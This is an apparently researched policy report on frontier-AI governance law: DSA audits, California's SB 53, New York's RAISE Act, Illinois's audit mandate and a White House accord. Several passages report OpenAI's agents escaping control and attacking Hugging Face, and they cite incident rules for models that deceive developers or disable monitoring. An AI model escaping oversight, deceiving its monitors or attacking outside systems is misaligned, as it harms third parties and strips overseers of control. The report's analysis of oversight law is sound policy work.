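Article 41 refers to the provider's management body, and the provider can be a European subsidiary. FTI audited an X company in Dublin, and Google Ireland Limited is responsible for Google's services. If the directors in Dublin do not decide which features to launch, a head of compliance could have full access to them but little influence on the product.

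### Commission action

No public Commission decision appears to depend on Article 41. By January 2026, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the DSA and opened 15 investigations as a result, by KPMG's count. The requests mostly concerned risk assessment and mitigation, followed by recommendation systems, advertising and the protection of minors. The Commission had concluded three cases, two with binding commitments and one with a fine.

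The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its advertising repository, the misleading design of its blue checkmark and researchers' access to data. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), the second audit of X, lists ten provisions on which the Commission had open proceedings against the company in August 2025. The list does not include Article 41, which requires the compliance function, even though FTI had publicly questioned the authority of X's compliance function a year earlier.

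The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaching Article 41, twice the maximum percentage in the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. But the Commission probably has easier cases to bring. Anyone can test whether an advertising repository works, whereas proving that a compliance officer lacked stature would require internal messages and meeting minutes. Positive audit opinions also give the Commission little reason to investigate a company's compliance function.

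### Product changes and paperwork

According to KPMG, the Act has led companies to recruit compliance officers and expand their second-line teams, and has led boards and engineers to pay more attention to compliance. KPMG is well placed to see these changes, but it sells audits and advice to the companies and offers no figures.

Platforms have also changed their products. Meta added an option for Facebook Dating users who don't want recommendations based on their activity, and several platforms have stopped showing any advertisements to minors. But the DSA has specific rules on both subjects, so companies might have made the same changes on legal advice alone. A launch that the head of compliance delayed, or a design that the head changed, would be better evidence of the compliance function's influence. None of the published audits described here documents such a case. Companies have little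 reason to publish one, so this is weak evidence that it never happens.

In one discouraging example, TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a version of its app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain in April 2024. Article 41 had applied to TikTok for more than seven months by then. The Commission opened proceedings because it suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of addiction before the launch. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and later made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. Its compliance function may have missed the launch, thought no new assessment was necessary, or objected without success, but TikTok changed the product only after the Commission stepped in.

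The first round of audit reports under the Act ran to almost 3,000 pages, by Deloitte's count, and FTI alone made 328 requests for information at X. Google (2025) objects that a negative opinion may concern only how a company documents its compliance, or a single isolated event. Its services complied with 94% of the audited duties in 2025 and still received negative overall opinions. The overall opinion does hide the difference between a company with one minor fault and one with twenty serious ones. But Google's objection also supports the critics, who think the audits focus too much on records.

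*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), from the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, makes that criticism in more detail. It faults the first audits, except FTI's, for using hollow criteria and avoiding the articles on systemic risk. Companies had also defined some of the benchmarks that auditors used to judge them. This resembles the hiring-tool provider that picks its own threshold, except that here an outsider certifies that the company has met it.

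X's replacement of FTI may make other auditors less strict, for fear of losing clients. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X switched to BDO the following year, while most companies kept their auditors. FTI had given negative opinions on subjects that the Commission was investigating. BDO declined to give any opinion on them, and all its other opinions on X were positive or positive with comments. X may have had other reasons for the change, and its compliance may have improved, but the switch could still discourage strict audits.

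OpenAI's first audit will be more informative if the auditor asks for evidence of the compliance function's influence as well as its structure. The auditor could take the ten most important changes to ChatGPT in 2027, find out when the head of compliance learned of each one, and check what happened to any objections she raised. This would require unredacted minutes, which FTI did not get from X.

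## Governance clauses in California and New York law

Under California and New York law, each large frontier developer writes its own frontier AI framework, which must cover ten subjects, including internal governance. The laws let the developer decide in its framework whether to appoint a head of compliance and protect that person from dismissal, both of which the EU requires of the largest online services.

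The developer must also publish and follow the framework, which makes its internal policy legally binding. A developer that ignored its own safety policy used to risk mainly bad publicity. Since January 2026, California has been able to sue it, so the company's lawyers have good reason to examine every "must" and "will" before publication.

### The governance clause in SB 53

California's law, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), applies to developers above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but only those with over $500 million in annual revenue need a framework. It must describe how the developer approaches:

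1. using national and international standards and industry best practices
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. reducing those risks
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. having third parties assess the risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. securing the weights of unreleased models
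8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. internal governance
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including models that get round oversight

The ninth item reads, in full, "Instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes." It does not mention a board, a risk officer or an auditor. A developer could give the whole job to one compliance manager who reports to the head of product, and could do so without specifying who has the power to stop a release.

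SB 53's governance clause requires practices that ensure the company carries out the processes in its framework, but it does not require anyone to assess whether those processes are good enough. In the earlier example of a filter that misses one dangerous request in twenty, a compliance manager could satisfy the clause by confirming that the team ran every test the company promised in its framework. SB 53 does not require the risk officer in that example to rerun the tests with better prompts.

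CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of the bill required a safety protocol that described testing procedures "in specific detail". From 2030, an independent auditor would also have reported each year on whether the developer had substantially complied with its protocol. The legislature dropped both requirements. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). His previous bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, included audits and a signed compliance statement.

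### Publication, reports and penalties

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not specify which version applies in the meantime. If the new version applies immediately, a developer could weaken its framework, release a model the next day and publish the change four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the old version applies until the new one is published, because the law requires compliance with a published framework. That seems the better reading, but no court has confirmed it.

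A large developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. The developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the redacted text for five years.

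SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The summaries go only to that office and are exempt from the state's public records law. A developer may use a powerful model for months before anyone outside the company sees it, and the summaries can alert the state to risks during that period. However, the office does not receive the underlying tests.

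Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four categories of incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents apparently injured nobody, so it might not have been reportable. That would depend largely on whether the agents deceived OpenAI's monitors and whether the cybersecurity test was designed to provoke that deception.

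The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. He can do so if a large developer:

- fails to publish or send a document that meets the law's requirements
- makes a prohibited statement
- fails to report an incident
- fails to comply with its own framework

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty equals about 26 minutes of sales. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so a court might treat a month of ignored procedures as one violation or as many. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but does not risk this penalty.

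### A reporting channel that reaches the board

SB 53's firmest structural duty is in its amendments to California's Labor Code. A large frontier developer must have a reasonable internal process for certain employees to anonymously report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

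This requirement leaves the company much less discretion than the governance clause does. If a tester reports in April that her manager deleted the worst results from a risk assessment, the company must update her on the investigation in May and again in June, and must give her report to the directors by the end of the quarter. The chief executive cannot lawfully withhold it from them. If the deleted results later matter in court, the directors will find it hard to claim they did not know about the report.

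The channel covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or a product engineer who sees the deleted results, may not qualify. On a six-person safety team, colleagues might also guess who sent an anonymous report.

The law prohibits retaliation against covered employees who take such concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An employee who sues over a dismissal, for example, must first show that her disclosure probably contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, a judge can make the company pay her legal fees.

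The $1 million penalty does not apply to a missing or defective channel, because the penalty clause covers a separate part of the law, so enforcement will depend heavily on employees willing to sue their employer.

### What New York removed

New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), known as the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It required large developers to write a safety and security protocol, which had to "Designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". This requirement was modest, since it did not specify how senior these people should be or prevent a company from choosing its head of product. But because the protocol had to designate them, investigators would have known whom to question first after an accident.

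The bill was much stricter than SB 53 in other ways. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries from a chemical weapon. Officials could ask to see the protocol with almost no redactions. Developers had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025), but only after agreeing changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment, S8828, on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the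 original article and replaced it with one modelled on California's law. The new article does not require developers to designate senior personnel.

Hochul's complaint had some basis as applied to the release ban, since nobody has settled what makes a risk from an AI model unreasonable. It is much less convincing as applied to the governance rule, because "designate senior personnel" is more specific than the phrase that replaced it, "internal governance practices".

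| | California, SB 53 | New York, June 2025 version | New York, as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance duty | Describe the approach to internal governance | Designate senior personnel responsible for compliance | Describe in detail how the company handles internal governance |
| Anonymous channel to officers and directors | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
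| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty for a later violation | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

California and New York require a developer's framework to cover the same ten subjects, but the introductory wording differs. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" them, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's summary, describes the two states' framework requirements as identical, but a company that publishes one framework for both states would be wise to follow New York's wording.

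### The new office in New York

The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. California divides oversight between its emergency services office and its attorney general, neither of which specialises in how companies govern themselves. A financial regulator has more experience of examining how companies are organised and who can overrule whom, although its examiners will need to learn about AI.

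To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay a share of the office's costs. The New York State Senate's text requires the statement to give the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other important information changes. The contacts, who could all be junior lawyers, are responsible for receiving officials' questions but not for compliance, unlike the senior personnel in the original bill.

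The registration rule appears to ban unregistered developers, but its penalty is weak. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, for failing to file or to correct false information, and can collect any unpaid share of the office's costs. It will also publish a list of the developers that have filed, which may be a stronger incentive than the fine because customers and journalists can see who is missing.

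New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents may have more effect on how companies organise themselves. It starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which means a company cannot delay the deadline by putting off a formal decision. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer "discovers" an incident. The law does not define that word, so Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* advises company lawyers to define it themselves. Under New York's rule, if an engineer finds on a Friday evening that a model has disabled its monitoring, someone with enough authority has to decide by Monday whether to report it. Large developers will probably need a duty officer and a written procedure, though the law mentions neither.

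New York also requires a developer to get the office's agreement before sending summaries of internal risk assessments on a schedule other than every three months, whereas California only requires the developer to inform the state.

The office's power to make rules could matter most for governance. It may adopt regulations to implement the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including requiring developers to send it their frameworks. It could probably require a developer to publish the job title of the person who approves releases and that person's reporting line. It would find it much harder to require the company to appoint an independent risk officer, since the law authorises additional disclosure requirements but does not mention changes to how a company is organised.

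### A thin paragraph and a detailed one

Suppose two large developers publish frameworks that differ only in their governance paragraphs. The first company writes:

> Senior leaders oversee our safety processes. We review our internal governance regularly and improve it where appropriate.

The second writes:

> The chief risk officer, who has no research or product duties, must approve in writing the release of any model above our high-risk threshold. If she refuses, only the board's safety committee can overrule her, and it must record its reasons. Internal audit checks all such releases every year.

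At both companies, the chief risk officer objects in writing to the release of a model above the threshold. The chief executive releases it the same week without consulting the board.

The second company has failed to comply with its own framework. To prove this, the attorney general would need the objection, the release date and minutes showing that the committee never discussed the matter. He could seek up to $1 million. If the transparency report claimed that the company had followed its release process, he could also allege a false statement. The company could defend that statement as reasonable and made in good faith, but this defence does not apply to the failure to follow the framework.

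The first company has probably not broken its promise, because its chief executive is a senior leader and he oversaw the decision. The attorney general could show that the paragraph was false if nobody had reviewed the company's governance for two years, but one meeting a year might count as "regularly".

The attorney general could also argue that the company's paragraph is too vague to satisfy the law. In California, the company would reply that it has described its approach, which is informal. The attorney general could answer that two sentences do not explain how anyone ensures that the company carries out its safety processes. A judge might agree, but the result is hard to predict. The argument is much stronger in New York, which requires a description "in detail", because the two sentences are general.

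The difference also affects the risk officer. In California, she can report the second company to the attorney general because it has violated SB 53, and the law protects her from retaliation. The first company commits no violation by overruling her, so the law would protect her report only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the release poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. That is harder to establish when the dispute is about whether the tests were adequate.

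The company with better governance on paper has therefore taken on more legal risk, and its risk officer has more protection. A cautious lawyer would advise that company to replace "must" with "will generally". The $1 million maximum penalty limits the incentive to do this, but a lawsuit also brings legal costs, the disclosure of embarrassing documents and attention from regulators elsewhere.

### OpenAI's framework and the first alleged violation

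A dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework began about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The framework required special safeguards for such models, to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

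OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It had concluded that the model lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

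The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the tests and appointed the people who judged the results. This is close to what Bamberger feared when he described regulation as delegation to firms. If a court accepted that the wording was ambiguous, the attorney general would struggle to prove a violation, so careless drafting could protect a developer as well as a weak promise does. The attorney general might instead argue that the clarification was a material change to the framework, which OpenAI had to disclose as a change and justify. But publication also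 helped in this dispute, because it let an outside group compare the release with the framework and force the company to explain its reading in public.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since taken much stronger action against OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He opened an investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, then sued the company on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) states that his office is also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

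The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and that it had told the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

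Bonta attributes the attack to an internal culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and ...", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

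The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. Bonta probably chose the older laws for their remedies. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the state would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to match the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

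California has announced no penalty under SB 53 itself. If the lawsuit succeeds, developers may learn more from a court order against OpenAI than from SB 53's governance clause about what adequate oversight requires. But the order would come after an attack and bind only OpenAI.

### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 Carnegie report by Ziosi and her co-authors, defends California's approach as a way to learn. Policymakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to reduce this dilemma by producing evidence about risks and how companies manage them. The report calls the law a critical first step and argues that it should not be the last. It recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also lists the level of detail in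 frameworks among the choices the state still has to make.

Several contributors to the report have since joined organisations with an interest in the law. One writer now works at Anthropic, another works at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group works at OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and they do not undermine its arguments.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53 to Nolan very differently. He called its standard a low floor because a company can adopt whatever safety plan it likes and change it as necessary, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. His description fits the governance clause almost exactly. It fits the anonymous reporting channel less well, because a company must have one regardless of what it promises in its framework.

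Even a weak framework is arguably informative, because officials can compare it with a competitor's and legislators can then raise the minimum. This argument is persuasive for the published documents but less so for the confidential ones. From January 2027, California will publish yearly reports on safety incidents and employees' disclosures, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. Because there are so few developers, officials may have to remove most of the useful detail to avoid identifying them.

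The bigger weakness is that the law so far relies much more on trust than on verification. SB 53 creates no inspectors and requires no audits, and the summaries that officials receive come from the companies. The attorney general can subpoena documents, but in OpenAI's case he did so only after the attack.

Many large developers could describe their governance in more detail with little extra work. Those that signed the EU's Code of Practice already have to tell the AI Office how they allocate responsibility for systemic risk. A state could ask developers to publish similar facts, such as who can stop a release, whom that person reports to, who can overrule the decision and how often this happened in the past year. New York's new office could probably require these disclosures under its power over publication, without new legislation. A company could still give its risk officer no real power,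 but it would have to say so or risk a penalty for a false statement.

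## Outside audits of internal controls in Illinois law, federal bills and the White House accord

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year to judge whether they follow the safety procedures in their published frameworks. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for a similar check but has no legal force.

Suppose a framework requires the chief risk officer to approve in writing every release above a danger threshold. An auditor would first examine whether the rule could work, such as whether the officer gets the test results before the launch date. She would then look for a signed approval for each of the year's releases. If three of eight approvals were dated after the launch, the board would learn from the audit that the company has a good rule but does not always follow it, which some managers may already have known.

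A frontier developer releases few major models, so an auditor can check every release. Smaller decisions, such as who may copy a model's weights, are more frequent, so she would have to sample them. If 4 of 40 such decisions bypassed the risk officer and she picks 10 at random, she has about a 30% chance of missing all four.

An audit could also trace how a company handled warnings from staff. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. An auditor might have alerted the directors in time, but only if her assignment covered internal testing and someone gave her those emails in the spring.

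### The Illinois audit

Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026 by votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July. Most of the law resembles those of California and New York, and it repeats California's clause on internal governance word for word. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the compulsory yearly audit as the significant step beyond those laws.

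The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028. The law requires developers to retain an auditor annually but sets no deadline for the first report, so the public may not see one until late 2028 or 2029.

Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Cooley describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act. DLA Piper (2026) limits it to the section on frontier AI frameworks, and the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* supports that reading. That section covers the framework and whether the company follows it, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk assessments and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report incidents to the state and the anonymous channel for bringing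 employees' concerns to the directors appear elsewhere in the Act. An auditor could discuss both as part of the company's internal controls, but does not have to decide whether the company complies with those requirements.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore hire specialists for the technical work. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

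These independence rules do not clearly cover auditors that also sell advice to the developer. Suppose a firm owns no shares in a developer and charges it a fixed fee of $2 million for the audit and another $30 million for advice. The Act does not define "financial interest", so a court might decide that the advisory contract counts or that only ownership does. The Act also requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and accountants' standards include independence rules that might catch this firm. It is less clear how those rules apply to an AI testing laboratory whose staff are not accountants. Unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, the Act does not limit how many years one firm may audit the same developer.

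The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are sensible for a document that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards, but they would be a serious obstacle if the developer applied them to all meeting minutes, because the auditor might later have no evidence to support a disputed finding.

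### What the auditor must report

The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the section
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls
- who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest
- the methods and the kinds of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

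The assessment of internal controls must cover the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementing the requirements. New York's legislature required developers to designate such people, then removed the requirement in its 2026 amendments. Illinois has partly restored it. A developer can still decide not to put anyone senior in charge, but its auditor would have to assess that decision in a report the company must publish.

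This could expose the company with the vague governance paragraph. Its chief executive could probably overrule the risk officer without breaking any promise, but the Illinois auditor must consider whether the risk officer has any real power. The auditor could find that the company had substantially complied and still write that its risk officer cannot stop a release.

How much of this would reach the public is uncertain. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, and send a copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact every copy on much the same grounds as in California, including trade secrets. The agency and the attorney general can ask for access, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. The attorney general would probably need a subpoena or a lawsuit to see the rest. A company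 that considers its release process a trade secret could therefore redact the most useful pages, even in the copies sent to the officials who enforce the law.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer violates the Act if it fails to have the audit done or breaks its own framework. A critical audit report is not itself a violation, although it may reveal that the developer broke its framework. The penalty clause does not apply to auditors, so an auditor who carelessly certifies a company risks reputational damage and perhaps a lawsuit from a client or investor, but not a fine under the Act.

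Cooley warns that regulators could use an audit report to find a developer's weaknesses, and that the report could become evidence in court. The firm advises developers to consider the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. This is ordinary legal advice, but a developer that relies too heavily on privilege may keep its most candid discussions of risk from the auditor.

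### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised:

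1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
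4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal and external reviewers, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

This is close to the three lines model, with an outside auditor added. The second layer gives one team work that the model keeps separate, so the team could design the repair for a faulty control and later judge whether the control works. The accord does not require the team to be independent of product development, and it gives nobody the power to stop a release.

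The board committee may be the most important layer, because directors can overrule a chief executive who wants to launch early. It will be weaker where one person controls the company. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so even directors who meet every formal test of independence depend on him for their seats.

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". According to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it sets no auditor qualifications, independence rules or test methods, and does not require anyone to publish the audit results. It also does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

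On 3 December, the administration and the companies set the first dates, which CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, reported from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. The companies will also "aim" to have their independent board committees meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

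These dates make it easier to check whether a company is following the accord, for example by hiring an auditor by New Year. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they would presumably audit against. A company could sensibly involve its auditor early to learn whether its draft standards are specific enough to test, though an auditor who helps write them may be reluctant to criticise them later. The White House statement also describes the auditor's task as monitoring model safety, and an auditor who monitored a company's models every day would be closer to being one of its controls than an independent judge of them.

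| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding state law | Voluntary |
| First date for an auditor | From 1 January 2028 | 31 December 2026 |
| Subject of the audit | Compliance with the framework section; internal controls | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work |
| Auditor's competence | Demonstrated, with access to frontier safety expertise | Not defined |
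| Auditor's independence | No financial interest; fee not tied to results | "Independent", not defined |
| Board committee | Not required | Required, and independent |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report | Not required |
| Penalty for having no audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |

The accord goes further than the Illinois law in some respects. Its auditors assess whether the controls work, while auditors under the Illinois law mainly check whether the company followed its own framework. The accord also starts a year earlier and gives the findings to independent directors. An audit under the accord could find that a company's procedure for monitoring agents failed to detect an escape even though the company followed it perfectly.

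### Whether the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the pledge

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the accord may have more force than it seems to. The companies made their promises in public, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, might be able to punish any that break them.

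The argument has a legal basis in the FTC's power to act against deceptive practices. Under its 1983 policy on deception, the FTC must show a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, on a matter likely to affect their choices. Since the late 1990s it has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

The accord's promises probably count as claims made to consumers, because the document states that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. The FTC also presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety matter to buyers. Proving that anyone was misled would be difficult, because it is hard to show that a company's controls were not "robust" or that it failed to "empower" a team. The promise to hire an auditor is much more specific. If a developer hired no auditor and still advertised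 in February that it met the accord, the FTC would have a good case. If the developer tried to hire one and was three weeks late, the case would be weak, since failing to keep a sincere promise is not usually deceptive. The word "aim" protects companies whose board committees do not meet in time.

Even a successful FTC case would normally produce an order and no fine, but the FTC can seek penalties if the company later violates the order. Such orders often last 20 years, so a company that breaks a voluntary commitment once could be legally bound to it for that long.

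It is even less certain that the FTC would bring a case. Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and that Trump did not mention the FTC when he named agencies that could deal with trouble. The omission is weak evidence, because he was talking about bad actors. A stronger reason for doubt is that the FTC would be suing a company for breaking an agreement that the president had signed and praised as self-policing.

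State attorneys general may be the more likely enforcers. California already bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois will too. A false claim that an independent auditor had approved a developer's safeguards could violate both laws. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on what the company told the public about its control over testing. A developer that makes no claims about its compliance would be much safer from such a case, which gives developers a reason to stay silent under a policy meant to build public confidence.

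### Federal bills and pre-emption

The accord itself acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Cato observes that some proposals in Congress take a similar approach, with internal risk procedures that independent auditors check. The main ones differ in how far they have progressed:

- The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would require disclosures and an outside audit, is a bill before the House of Representatives and still under revision.
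- The Great American AI Act is a draft.
- Anthropic has proposed its own draft bill.
- Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a framework for legislation.

The first three could change substantially before anyone votes on them, and a framework still has to become a bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed lapse with it. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will therefore almost certainly have to reintroduce it in the Congress that voters elected in November. Duball describes Congress as at an impasse and Trump as opposed to federal legislation. He also reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called an earlier set of congressional proposals obsolete because the technology had moved on.

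Under the rule of pre-emption, a valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it or that Congress has decided to displace. A federal statute could remove the state duties entirely, leave them in place, or set a minimum that states may exceed. The White House accord is not a law, so it does not pre-empt state law.

Illinois has prepared for a federal law that does not override state law. Its emergency management agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance whose incident reporting rules and independent audits are substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones or stricter. The federal rules must also aim to deal with catastrophic risk in an equivalent way. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead of the state ones. If it fails to meet them, it violates the Illinois law, so the state's attorney general can still sue.

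| Federal audit rules | Does the federal law override state audits? | Effect in Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent or stricter | No | A developer may choose the federal audit, if the other conditions are met |
| Weaker | No | A developer must satisfy both |
| Equivalent, stricter or weaker | Yes | The Illinois audit falls away |

Supporters of state regulation worry about the case in the last row. If Congress overrode state audits and required only a brief yearly review, the equivalence clause could not preserve the stricter Illinois audit, because Congress can pre-empt state law without the state's consent. A developer that dislikes the Illinois audit has until 2028 to persuade Congress to pass such a law.

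To qualify under the clause, a federal law must require audits of incident reporting, but the Illinois audit does not clearly cover the section on incident reporting. The agency may have to require more of a federal law than Illinois requires of its own auditors, or interpret "substantially equivalent" generously.

The accord could not qualify in its present form because it is a set of company commitments and does not require incident reporting. Federal guidance that adopted the accord's four layers might come closer to qualifying, since the Illinois clause accepts guidance documents, but it would still need reporting rules and an actual audit requirement.

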